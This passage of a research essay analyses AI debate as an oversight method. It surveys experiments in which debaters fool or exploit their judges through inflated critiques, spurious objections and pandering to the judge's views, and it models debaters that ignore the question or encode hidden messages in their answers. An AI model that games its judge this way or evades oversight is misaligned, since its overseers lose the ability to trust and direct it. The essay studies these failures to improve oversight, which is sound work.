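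Even that benefit depended on a word limit. When Bob could write as much as he liked, his critiques grew longer, he won on almost every problem, and the team reports that accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words on his critiques kept the game balanced, though he still used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. The team thinks debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them, and suspects that strong enough optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge. They can tolerate some bad behavior from Bob because they keep only Alice's first answer when training ends.

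The Google DeepMind paper discusses a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier mathematics. Alice's counterpart became more accurate too, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* uses best-of-N to approximate training with less compute. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic better at winning added little. The group worries that on hard-to-check questions, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate.

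Alice could not have won any of this with an answer that didn't address the question, because her solution had to end with a formatted final answer. If that was missing, a penalty replaced whatever reward the judge had given her.

Still, some of what the debaters learned resembles the small adjustments to the question that Collman expects as a first step away from it. Alice sometimes declared a problem flawed, and the judge often rewarded her for it when she argued without Bob. Bob complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. But both debaters were trying to win an argument about correctness, and neither offered the judge anything more useful than the answer.

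Two smaller results from the same paper matter more for his argument. In one test, the team told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but after training he behaved just like a Bob told to attack. In another, they told Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned to ignore that instruction because correct answers won more often. If training overrides instructions this easily when another strategy wins more, telling debaters to stick to the question won't help much unless judges also reward them for it.

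The team also tried showing the judge two solutions side by side, without a critic. Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster than a judge who saw only one solution, because the judge chose between the two on grounds other than correctness. The judge in the original debate game also compares two answers, and so may be more open to irrelevant considerations than a judge who only has to say whether an answer is right. The experiment doesn't show that those considerations would include the greater good.

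### Debaters and judges with opinions of their own

The clearest evidence that debaters pick a position to please the judge comes from questions with no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models repeatedly answered moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and the researchers kept the 145 on which the models answered consistently. They then described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which of two positions it preferred to defend. For example, a model that put duty before retribution might be told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes.

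The models tended to choose the judge's presumed side over their own. Nobody had trained them to win debates, so they already had this tendency. It is a small version of the step in Collman's argument where a debater works out which output this particular judge will reward. Here the models chose between two positions, both of which answered the question. With free-form answers, the same tendency could lead a debater to give an output that doesn't answer the question, if it expects the judge to reward that.

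The models were more persuasive to the judge, also a model, when they defended their own beliefs. But when a different model compared the arguments directly, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. The more relevant arguments therefore tended not to win, though using different models to judge and to rate may explain part of the gap. When the debaters took turns, the judge also favored whoever spoke second, an effect unrelated to the merits of either side.

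Judges have prior opinions too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half held a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again.

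Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell slightly from 51.3% to 48.8% in consultancy. But the people in the debate condition began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and 42.4% of their verdicts were still wrong after the debate. Combining several people's verdicts helped. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, group accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%.

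Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0% (which could be chance), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 an initial false belief, reading a debate made it slightly more likely to stand by the false statement. This complicates the plan to let models judge most debates in place of people, because a model that matches human verdicts well on average could still respond to the arguments differently than people do.

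Carro and colleagues asked people which statement they *believed* was correct. That is the right question for studying mistaken beliefs, but it can't show whether a judge would believe one statement and reward another. The participants also had no reason to reward a statement they didn't believe, since their choice didn't train the debaters.

### How persuasive are these systems?

Besides offering valuable information, Collman's debater has to persuade the judge to break a rule for it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current systems persuade people, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

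The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it another 4.6 points. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

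The donations are the more relevant result, because those people acted on what the AI told them and gave up money to do it. But giving to charity breaks no rule, and none of these conversations included a second AI to point out what the first had left out. The experiments also didn't test whether people's views became more accurate. They show that a debater could put a strong case to a judge, but not how a judge would respond when the opponent is equally strong.

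The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters averaged 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 51 words and to human writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Together with Bob's word limit, this suggests that short statements do protect against persuasion. But tight limits also strengthen Collman's argument. Developers could avoid part of this conflict by limiting the critiques and leaving more room for the opening answer, as Google DeepMind did.

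### Free-form answers

Experiments with answers that no program can check are much rarer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) had models write summaries on a given topic and criticize them, to help people find flaws. They also estimated the effect of training a two-step debate, with an answer and one critique. To do this, they selected the critiques that a model predicted people would find most helpful and measured how well these distinguished an honest answer from a misleading one. This worked less well than using a model that directly scored how open an answer was to criticism. They concluded that a naive two-step debate would probably do worse on this task than ordinary training on human preferences.

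A summary can stray from its topic, so the format at least allows the behavior Collman describes. But the experiment compared honest answers with misleading ones, so it didn't test whether something other than an answer would do better.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on free-form writing and code, using a critic that looks for the model's most likely mistakes. An external check then decides whether the critic is right. The model is free to choose its output, but no judge who might weigh consequences makes the decision, so the experiment doesn't test the argument either.

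| Study | What could a debater answer? | Did debate make judgments more accurate? | Could an off-question answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues | One assigned option | Yes, with a hidden text | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | An assigned option, or a choice of option | Mixed when the judge sees everything | No |
| Carro and colleagues, 2025 | One of two positions | No right answers to score | No |
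| Elasky and colleagues | Its own solution | In three of five pairings | Only if the judge mistook it for a correct solution |
| Jiang and colleagues | One of a fixed set | Less than collaboration did | No |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Its own solution, with a required final answer | It kept the judge from getting worse | No, a penalty applied |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | One assigned statement | Yes for people, mixed for models | No |
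| Saunders and colleagues | Its own summary | Probably less than ordinary preference training would | Possible, but not what they tested |

### An experiment that would test it

An experiment to test Collman's argument would need free-form answers, a judge who knows that the verdict trains the debaters, and true information that the judge would value more than the answer. It would measure how often debaters say something else instead of answering the question as they get better at winning.

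Suppose people earn a bonus by solving puzzles, and before each puzzle they judge a short debate about an unrelated factual question. Both debaters know the answer, along with tips that would help with later puzzles. The researchers have checked every tip, so a judge who rewards one hasn't been deceived. The length limit leaves room for the answer or a tip, but not both. To test concern for other people as well, the bonus could go to a charity.

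Both outputs stay visible, so the only reason to reward a tip is to get more tips later. If 20 debates remain, each win for a tip makes tips 5 percentage points more likely in each of them, a tip is worth $2 and a direct answer 20 cents, then breaking the rule gains the judge

20 × 0.05 × ($2.00 − $0.20) = $1.80

The researchers would have to actually update the debaters in this way, so that what they told the judges was true. A second group of judges would see debaters that never change, and would know this. These judges would gain nothing by rewarding tips, so the difference between the groups would show how much the training signal matters.

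After each debate, the judge would say which output better answers the question, with a small payment for getting this right, and would separately choose the winner. If the judge says one debater's output answers the question better but chooses the other debater as the winner, the judge has done what Collman predicts. The instructions should also vary between "pick the output that best answers the question" and "pick the most useful true thing", because a judge who rewards a tip clearly violates only the first instruction.

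As a first stage, researchers could pit tips directly against correct answers and count the wins, without any training. Training will favor tips only if they win more than half the time. Distinguishing a 10% win rate from a 20% one takes about 200 verdicts per group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study the size of the one by Carro and colleagues would be more than large enough to compare two groups.

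The second stage would make the debaters better at winning. They could write 1, 4, 16 or 64 openings and use the one that a model of the human judges scores highest, and later versions could learn by self-play. At each skill level, raters who don't know the verdicts would count the openings that fail to address the question. In larger experiments a stronger model could do the rating, much as the Google DeepMind team suggests using one as a stand-in for the truth on tasks without checkable answers. If Collman is right about ordinary judges, the off-question rate should rise with skill, and sooner when tips are worth more.

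If it stayed flat, that would count against him only for information of about that value, so the researchers should raise the value of the tips until judges start to give in or the money runs out. They can't test stakes as high as a building fire this way, so they would have to ask people what they would do. Those answers are weaker evidence than verdicts where the judge has something to lose.

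## Which questions are affected, and how capable must the debaters be?

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, but they want to use it on harder material. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about experiments with code and logic puzzles, gives research proposals and experimental plans as examples. Questions about such material also leave a debater the most room to say something that doesn't answer the question.

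### Sorting the questions

According to *Semantics of Questions*, a direct answer gives exactly the kind and amount of information the question requests. If someone wants to know everybody who likes Mary, "Only John likes Mary" is a direct answer, but "John likes Mary" isn't, because it leaves open whether anybody else does.

Several features of a question affect how easily an off-question answer could beat the direct one:

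| Feature of the question | Example | An off-question answer |
|---|---|---|
| Closed answer set | Is 751 prime, yes or no? | None, since the debaters can only say yes or no |
| Open answer set | How can our town reduce traffic accidents? | The town's drinking water contains lead |
| Less important than other things the debaters know | Which font should the hospital use for its leaflet? | The hospital's backup generator doesn't work |
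| As important as anything the debaters know | How can we contain this outbreak? | Nothing, until the debaters learn of a worse threat |
| False assumption | Which antibiotic will cure my flu? | Advice about saving for retirement |
| Request for a fact | When did this bridge open? | One of the bridge's cables has cracked |
| Request for advice | Which of these two jobs should I take? | The lump on your neck needs a doctor's attention |
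| Request for a plan | How should we evacuate the school in a fire? | A cheaper way to treat malaria |

Whether an open question gets a direct answer depends mostly on how important that answer is compared with what else the debaters could tell the judge. The direct answer about the outbreak wins only while the debaters know of nothing more urgent.

Factual answers and plans differ mainly in length. The year the bridge opened is a short answer, like "4", so a debater can give it and still mention the cracked cable. An evacuation plan is longer, and the debater may have to cut it to make room to discuss malaria.

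It is harder to say what counts as an answer when the question asks for advice. If a debater tells the job seeker to turn down both jobs and go back to college, judges could reasonably disagree about whether that answers the question. Irving and colleagues also want to use debate to assess proposed actions. In those debates, the judge is supposed to weigh the proposed action's consequences, and breaks the rules only by weighing the consequences of an unrelated action or of the verdict itself.

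### Which questions favor the truth?

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey ask for which questions the true answer wins. Their examples range from systems of equations and games of Go to choosing a restaurant and comparing two immigration policies. The most convincing answer is also the most accurate for equations and Go, because it is easy to see who has won, but a convincing lie may beat the truth for restaurants and immigration.

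In their formal model, the debaters can see the world but the judge can't. Each debater picks an answer from a set of legal answers, and they take turns making arguments. The judge then runs one experiment to check something about the world. Each debater receives a payoff between −1 and 1, and the two payoffs add up to zero. The outcome of the debate is the answer given by the debater with the higher payoff, and a separate function, τ, measures how far that outcome is from the truth. A debate promotes truth if optimal play always leads to an outcome with τ = 0.

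The debaters care only about the payoff, and the model doesn't guarantee that a higher payoff means a lower τ, which measures error on the question asked. Collman's judge fits this framework, with payoffs that reward valuable information and τ unchanged.

To prove anything, Kovařík and Carey need a simpler game, which they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, and each argument reveals the true value of one. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a statement is true. In N rounds, each debater reveals N features, after which the judge calculates an expected answer, b. If Alice answers x and Bob answers y, Alice's payoff is

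|b − y| − |b − x|

so she does well if her answer is closer than Bob's to what the judge now believes.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if its deck, cables and foundations are all sound, and the judge starts by giving each part an independent 50% chance of being sound. All three are sound, so the true answer is 1. Alice answers 1 and shows the judge that one part is sound in each round. Bob gains nothing by mentioning the parts, so he talks about something irrelevant, such as the paint. The judge gives the bridge a 1/4 chance of being safe after one round, 1/2 after two, and 1 after three. If the debate stops after two rounds, Bob can beat Alice by answering 1/2, because her payoff is then |1/2 − 1/2| − |1/2 − 1| = −1/2. Alice avoids this loss only if the debate lasts three rounds.

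Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds are enough for any question that depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal them all. If the question depends on one more feature, the error can be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages 1/2. One such question is whether a lamp is on when flipping any of three switches reverses it. Until the judge knows the position of every switch, the chance that the lamp is on stays at 50%.

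A dishonest debater can also use up an honest one's statements. If Bob reveals an unlikely problem, such as a crack beside the deck, Alice may have to spend a statement on an equally unlikely fix. In a three-round debate, that would leave her one statement short.

The right answer to many requests for advice depends on independent points for and against. Suppose a car has one serious fault, which divides the odds that it will suit you by 8, and three good points, which multiply the odds by 4, 2 and 2. If the odds start out even, the complete evidence makes them 16 to 8, or 2 to 1 in favor of the car. But after one round, in which each debater gives their strongest point, the odds are 4 to 8, or 2 to 1 against. Bob, who argues against the car, then has no more faults to raise, and two more rounds bring the judge to the right odds.

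Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably far from promoting truth if swapping the order in which the debaters speak makes a large difference to their payoffs. Carro and colleagues report moral debates in which the judge favored the second speaker, and by this standard those debates look unreliable.

### Adding useful facts to the model

Every answer in a feature debate is a number between 0 and 1, so no answer can be off-question. We can introduce Collman's concern by making one change to Kovařík and Carey's model. Suppose the judge also gives a debater 0.4 points for each useful fact unrelated to the bridge, and takes the same amount from the opponent.

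In the three-round debate, Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0. Alice uses all three of her statements to prove that the bridge is safe, which earns her 1 point. Bob uses his three to give useful but unrelated facts, which earn him 1.2 points, so he wins even though the judge knows his answer is false. Alice would do even worse if she also gave useful facts, because she could no longer finish her proof.

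Under these rules, the truth beats Bob's answer only if each unrelated fact is worth less than 1/3 of a point. If the bridge had one part and the debate one round, the truth would win as long as each fact was worth less than a full point. An answer that takes longer to prove is easier to beat because the opponent can fill the same time with other things the judge values.

### Knowing what to ask

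More capable debaters have more to offer besides a direct answer. Collman expects the problem to arise once a system is better than its users at answering "What question is most useful to ask next?", because it will then often be able to find information more useful than a direct answer. His intuition is that a system for general questions may reach this point quite soon after it becomes useful. He admits this is vague and doesn't offer a way to measure it.

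A system that can choose a better question than its users, and answer it, can give them something more valuable than the direct answer. But people rarely look for the most useful question, so even a system that is worse than they are at choosing questions may have more important information. A smoke detector can't choose questions at all, but in a burning building its alarm is more useful than a good answer to a question about lunch. A system probably needs less capability to improve on the direct answer when the question is idle than when a team of experts has spent a month choosing it.

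Having something more valuable to say isn't enough to win. The off-question answer also has to make up for whatever harm the judge sees in breaking the rules. In the earlier model of the training signal, the off-question answer wins when n × d × (u − v) > c, which we can rewrite as

u − v > c ÷ (n × d)

The right-hand side is the margin the debater needs. With the earlier figures, n × d is 1 and c is 100, so if a direct answer is worth 1 unit, an off-question answer must be worth more than 101. The earlier debater, whose off-question answers are worth 20 units, may have passed Collman's threshold but should still answer the question.

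The judge also has to believe that the information is valuable. A judge who thinks a 500-unit proposal has a 10% chance of working will value it at 50 units, and the direct answer will win. To beat the direct answer, the debater needs either a much better proposal or enough evidence and persuasive skill to raise the judge's confidence.

Collman expects nearly all human judges to give in eventually, but at very different levels of debater ability. He thinks developers are unlikely to get all the work they need from debate before then, and would at least want a strong argument that they could. His doubt seems reasonable, because people want debate for questions they can't answer or check themselves, and a system that can help with those may also be able to identify other questions they should be asking.

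Narrow systems are an exception, and Collman can imagine some for which this won't be a practical problem for a long time. A program limited to Go can't provide information about disease, and its users probably know what they want from it. A system that only inspects bridges could still respond to a question about one bridge with a warning about another, but its range of possible distractions is much smaller. A debater built from a general language model is harder to keep narrow because the model already contains information about many other subjects.

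### From clarifying to ignoring

If a town asks, "When should we hold the street fair?", the gradual slide Collman expects, with stronger and stronger arguments for each step, might look like this.

| Stage | What the debater might say |
|---|---|
| Answering | June 12. |
| Clarifying | June 12, if you want the largest crowd. |
| Adjusting | June 12, but hold it in the park. |
| Generalizing | Hold all your outdoor events in June, when it rains least. |
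| Extending | June 12, with first-aid posts here and road closures there. |
| Appending | June 12. Also, a pump in your flood barrier is failing. |
| Ignoring | A pump in your flood barrier is failing. Replace it before the autumn tides. |

A good adviser would often clarify or adjust a question, so the judge has good reason to reward the early stages. Each later stage differs only slightly from the one before, which makes it hard to say where the judge should object.

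Collman described debaters shifting space away from the direct answer bit by bit, but he meant only to show that no sudden jump is needed. When a commenter pointed out that training adjusts the debater's parameters rather than the bits of its answer, he agreed and said he didn't expect real training to follow that exact path.

### Why asking something else stops working

If debaters are bad at chemistry, developers can ask them more chemistry questions, and the verdicts will train them to give better answers. This stops working once the debaters ignore the question and argue about flood barriers, epidemics or whatever else the judge values most. The debaters may still improve, but the developers can no longer choose which subjects they improve in.

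To change what the debaters discuss, developers would have to change the actual situation, for instance by replacing the pump, so that another topic becomes the most valuable. Otherwise, training works through topics in the order of the judge's priorities and reaches chemistry only after the topics that rank above it.

Developers would lose this control gradually. If the debaters answer 90% of chemistry questions directly, developers need to ask about 1,111 questions to get 1,000 debates about chemistry. At 10%, they need to ask 10,000, and at 0%, they can't get those debates by asking more questions.

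For the same reason, asking only low-stakes questions does not make debate safe. A debater asked where to have dinner could respond with a plan to release genetically modified mosquitoes, which could do much more damage than a bad restaurant recommendation.

The extra freedom also makes it easier to find something that will fool the judge. Suppose each possible output has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting some bias of the judge. If the debaters can choose among 50 restaurants, the chance that at least one recommendation would exploit a bias is about 0.5%. If they can choose among 100,000 proposals on any subject, the chance is over 99.99%.

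If the debaters choose the subject, they can move the debate away from the questions on which developers tested the judges. This weakens the assumption of good human input in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

### Correcting a bad question

A debater is sometimes right not to give a direct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Which antibiotic will cure my flu?" presupposes that some antibiotic will. A debater who says that antibiotics don't work against flu gives a corrective answer, which most theorists don't count as direct. A judge who rewarded only direct answers would train debaters to name an antibiotic.

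Questions that contain a false assumption are fairly common. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found one in about 13% of 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In December 2025 tests, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that even models that reason before responding left 26–42% of false claims unchallenged. When users demanded an article with evidence for the claim, the figure was 37–70%.

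But methods that catch more false assumptions also tend to reject more true ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognized 93.7% of false assumptions but accepted only 76.3% of true ones. Suppose it performed equally well on 1,000 ordinary questions, each with one assumption, and that 130 of those assumptions were false. It would correct about 122 false assumptions and 206 true ones, so about 63% of its corrections would be wrong. If well-meaning debaters made this many mistakes, a debater who wanted to avoid a good question could easily pass off the evasion as a correction.

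To tell the two apart, an observer can start by checking whether the output addresses something the question assumes. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a model that does this kind of scoring. The model receives the question, its false assumption and the correct information. It scores a response 1 if the response corrects the assumption, rejects it or suitably reframes the question, and 0 if the response treats the assumption as true. Retirement advice does neither, so an observer of debates would need a third category for outputs that ignore the question. The observer would also need independent evidence that the assumption is false, because, unlike the scoring model, the observer isn't given that information in advance.

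The observer could also change the question and see whether the output changes. If someone asks "How can I avoid catching flu?" instead, a debater has much less reason to say that antibiotics won't cure flu. Retirement advice would be as relevant as before, so if it appears again, the debater is probably ignoring the question. This doesn't show whether the debater is right to ignore it, because a warning about a fire would also stay the same. The observer would still have to check whether there was a fire.

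## Does restricting the permitted answers solve the problem, and at what cost?

The simplest way to keep debaters on the question is to limit them to a short list of answers. If someone asks whether 751 is prime and the debaters can only say yes or no, neither can open with a warning about a flood barrier. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question*, Collman thinks this restriction removes the problem in practice but not in principle, and makes debate much less useful.

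### How much room an option leaves

A choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits. That is one bit for yes or no, two for four options, and about 20 for a million. A free-form answer of 250 characters carries about 250 bits, enough for Bob to sketch a plan to reduce existential risk. If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the judge can still ask which one would be better for the world if selected, but either answer conveys only a view about 751.

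Restricting the permitted answers works only if somebody fixes the options before the debaters choose. In the original game, the debaters write the two answers themselves, and the user receives the full text of the winning one, even though the judge's verdict carries only one bit there too.

In theory, debaters could still hide a message in their answers to many questions, since a thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits. But a message unrelated to the questions would match the right answers only about half the time, so the judge would have to reward around 500 wrong answers for debaters to send it.

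### What the judge can still do

Collman says "in principle" because a judge can pick the wrong option for the sake of its consequences. Suppose a vaccine did cause a patient's illness, and the debate is about whether it did. The debater defending "no" could argue that a "yes" verdict will frighten thousands of people away from a life-saving vaccine. The judge may then choose "no" despite believing the answer is "yes". Shortening the answer doesn't help here, because the judge is worried about the effects of the right answer itself.

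The debaters' later statements also stay free-form. A debater defending "no" can use them to reveal that a pump in the flood barrier is failing, and ask the judge for the win so that future debaters will reveal more. Bob won the feature debate about the bridge similarly, with a false answer and some useful but unrelated facts.

Restricting the permitted answers makes failures harder to notice. Someone who asks about fonts and is told about a backup generator can see that the question wasn't answered, but a wrong "no" looks the same as a correct one.

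This should happen much less often than question-ignoring because the judge has less to gain. After training, users see only the opening answer, so rewarding an off-question opening answer changes what every later user reads. Rewarding an off-question statement changes only what people see when they read a debate. In the earlier model of the training signal, with 10,000 debates remaining, the judge gained 999 units and lost 100 if Bob won. If a second AI model judges most of those debates and people read only one in 100, the gain falls to about 10 units and Alice wins. The loss probably rises too, since the judge would be training the debaters to give a wrong answer.

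Holland and colleagues examine what happens if a debater has an aim besides winning. In the version of doubly-efficient debate they study, one debater reports a series of probabilities and can shift each one slightly without losing. The debater can convey very little through each shift, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a long debate about a yes-or-no question, the debater can therefore convey a good deal besides yes or no.

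### Committing to a digit

There is early evidence that fixing a debater's claim in advance makes lying harder. In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs acted as debaters and could see the whole digit. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the four or six pixels the debaters revealed, one at a time, and they couldn't misreport a pixel. One debater was honest, and the other tried to make the judge classify the image as a different digit.

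In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and won if the judge rated that digit more likely than the true one. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could begin by suggesting an 8 and switch to a 3 if the honest player's pixels made that easier.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player's wins, lie not fixed | Honest player's wins, lie fixed |
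|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns average the games in which the honest player went first and those in which it went second. The liar could try all nine false digits on each image and needed only one to succeed, so committing took away only its chance to change its story. That chance evidently helped it a lot. With four pixels, commitment raised the honest player's win rate from 51.0% to 83.8% in the games in which it went first.

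The lies that still worked were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. Restricting what debaters may show can therefore hurt the honest side too.

All of this concerns lying and tells us almost nothing about ignoring the question. These players stayed on the question because they could only answer with one of ten digits, and the judge was a fixed program that evaluated only digits. Commitment wouldn't stop Bob from ignoring a question in the ordinary game, where debaters already state their answers at the start, because he can commit to a plan for reducing existential risk as firmly as to a digit.

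### Assigning the sides

Many experiments go further and assign each debater an option to defend. Vanessa Kosoy favored this arrangement in a 2020 online discussion that Abram Demski started about how judges should decide. Demski was worried about requiring two debaters to give different answers. If one answers first, it will usually take the best answer, and the judge will learn to trust whoever went first. If they answer at the same time, two copies of the same network will often give the same answer and have nothing to debate.

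Kosoy replied that she had always pictured a yes-or-no question, with one debater arguing for yes and the other for no. Demski later described her proposal more broadly, as multiple-choice questions with assigned positions. He thought it basically dealt with his concern, because the judge no longer has a reason to expect one side to be right.

Neither of them was trying to solve Collman's problem, which he described the following year. Assigning positions doesn't add much to a closed answer set as a solution, and it may make the problem worse. Debaters who choose freely can both pick the right answer, but if a developer assigns the sides of a yes-or-no question, one debater has to defend the wrong answer. That debater has a weak case and so has the most to gain by changing the subject.

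Assigned positions also lose an advantage that Irving and colleagues valued in their game, where nobody earns a reward for deliberately fooling the judge, so developers aren't explicitly training a system to deceive. Elasky and Nakasako, who published experiments with freely chosen positions in February 2026, object to assigned ones for the same reason. With assigned positions, the debate is also no longer optional after training. Someone has to run it and read the verdict every time, because debaters who have learned to defend whatever position they receive can't tell the user which side is right.

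Some models have also been poor at defending the wrong side. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience had to pick the correct output of a piece of code, with help from language models that argued for one output or the other. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wouldn't argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Researchers can learn little from a debate with one weak side about what happens when both sides are strong.

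### "It depends"

Demski also passed on Misha Yagudin's objection that the right answer to too many yes-or-no questions is "it depends" or "both are wrong". Whether a bridge is safe to cross, for example, depends on the weight of the truck. Demski concluded that we need free-form answers to get the most useful replies, which expose a wrong or fuzzy assumption in the question, and that if we insist on yes or no, the debaters will end up arguing about what the question means.

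Collman also sees a safety problem with restricting the answers, because sometimes the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding. If someone asks which of two antibiotics will cure their flu, both permitted answers are bad.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal goes in the opposite direction. Demski describes it as a debate over two claims that may be unrelated, though he warns that his account may leave out parts that mattered to Garrabrant. Each side defends one claim and criticizes the other side's defense, and the judge decides which side did better. To get advice from the trained system, a user asks it to defend a specially worded claim, such as that the user will build a rocket by following the first suggestion in the defense.

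This responds to a real difficulty, though it sounds perverse. Two answers to the same question can be very hard to compare. If the question is about irrigation, one answer might be about fluid mechanics and another about who should pay. Garrabrant's version at least makes it obvious that the judge is comparing unlike things. Rohin Shah replied that the case for debate's safety rests on evenly matched players looking for flaws in each other's arguments, which doesn't require a shared question. He still thought a shared question makes the comparison easier.

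Garrabrant's proposal could help or hurt for Collman's purposes. If the judge scores each side only on how well it established its own claim, a side gains nothing by reporting news about a flood barrier. But "did better" is vague, and a judge comparing a claim about rockets with a claim about rainfall may easily start considering which side said something more important. The user's answer also comes from a free-form defense, which can contain any suggestion.

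### Twenty debates for one answer

If the possible answers are known but numerous, people can reach the right one through a series of yes-or-no debates, as in twenty questions. Each debate halves the list, so it takes 20 debates to choose among about a million answers (2^20 = 1,048,576).

Every debate must reach the right result, because a single wrong one discards the correct answer. If each debate is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each is right 99% of the time, the chance rises to about 82%. For a 90% chance that the final answer is correct, each debate would need to be right about 99.5% of the time.

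| Accuracy of each debate | 10 debates (about 1,000 answers) | 20 debates (about a million answers) | 250 debates (about as many answers as 250 characters allow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | Less than 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 78% |

Human judges in the experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues were right 88% of the time. At that rate, they would judge 20 debates in a row correctly only about 8% of the time.

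Repetition helps if the judge's errors are random. Holding each debate three times and taking the majority verdict raises accuracy on each question from 95% to about 99.3%, and the chance of getting all 20 right from 36% to about 86%. But this takes 60 debates instead of 20. It also doesn't correct a judge who gets the same question wrong each time for the same reason, such as a bias or a conviction that the true answer would do harm.

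There may be no good way to halve the list. Halving is easy if the question is what year a bridge opened, because the first debate can be about whether it opened before 1950. It is much harder to divide all possible plans for reducing traffic accidents into two equal groups that a judge can tell apart. We could spell out the best plan letter by letter, starting with whether its first letter falls between A and M, but no judge could assess the arguments. And 250 such verdicts would produce 250 bits of free text, which again leaves room for a flood barrier.

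Collman thinks this inefficiency is itself a safety problem. If restricted debate is much slower than the alternatives or covers far fewer questions, developers will use something else, and its safety won't benefit anyone. He concedes that restricted debate may still be a good idea if it turns out to be the only safe approach.

### Who writes the options?

If people write the options themselves, the system can only pick from answers they have already thought of. This is fine for choosing a diagnosis from a standard list, but it is a serious limitation for a research question, where the reason to ask a more capable system is that it may suggest something new.

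If the debaters write the options, the original problem arises when they choose what to propose. A debater whose reward depends on the judge choosing its option still has the same reason to propose "Replace the pump in your flood barrier", whatever the question was.

A separate model could write the list of permitted answers. As long as its training doesn't depend on which option wins, that training won't reward it for including off-question ones. But its suggestions may be worse, because it also won't be rewarded for finding the answer that would survive a debate. A person could also remove irrelevant options before the debate begins. That person would face less pressure than the judge does, since nobody has yet argued for any option. But a short option such as "Your house is on fire" can be persuasive without any supporting argument.

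### None of these

Adding "none of these" to a list of four options raises the limit only slightly, from 2 bits to about 2.3. The extra option covers both a missing answer and a false assumption, so the person with flu at least isn't given the name of an antibiotic. They still won't know why none of the options was right unless they read the debate or ask again.

Getting judges to reject both answers is harder than giving them the option. Elasky and Nakasako had two debaters write solutions to the same programming task and allowed the judge to decide that both were right or both were wrong. In one condition, with GPT-5-mini as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge, when both programs were wrong, the judge was right in 11% of cases after a debate, compared with 62% when each debater defended its program without engaging with the other. Overall, the judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when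 it saw no arguments and 90% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

That result comes from one condition with small models, and both programs were correct in 82% of its rounds, so cases with two wrong programs were fairly rare. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win. But the explanation is plausible for human judges too, and it suggests that "none of these" needs a debater assigned to argue for it. Each debater had a program to defend and little reason to argue that both were wrong.

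If "none of these" has an advocate, debate could become useless because the winning strategy might be to find a small fault in every option. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem with debaters who admit ignorance, where debate is useless if the winning strategy is always to argue that nobody can know. We would notice if judges chose "none of these" all the time, but it would be much harder to notice the cases in which it was the right answer and lost.

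### One free answer and a yes-or-no verdict

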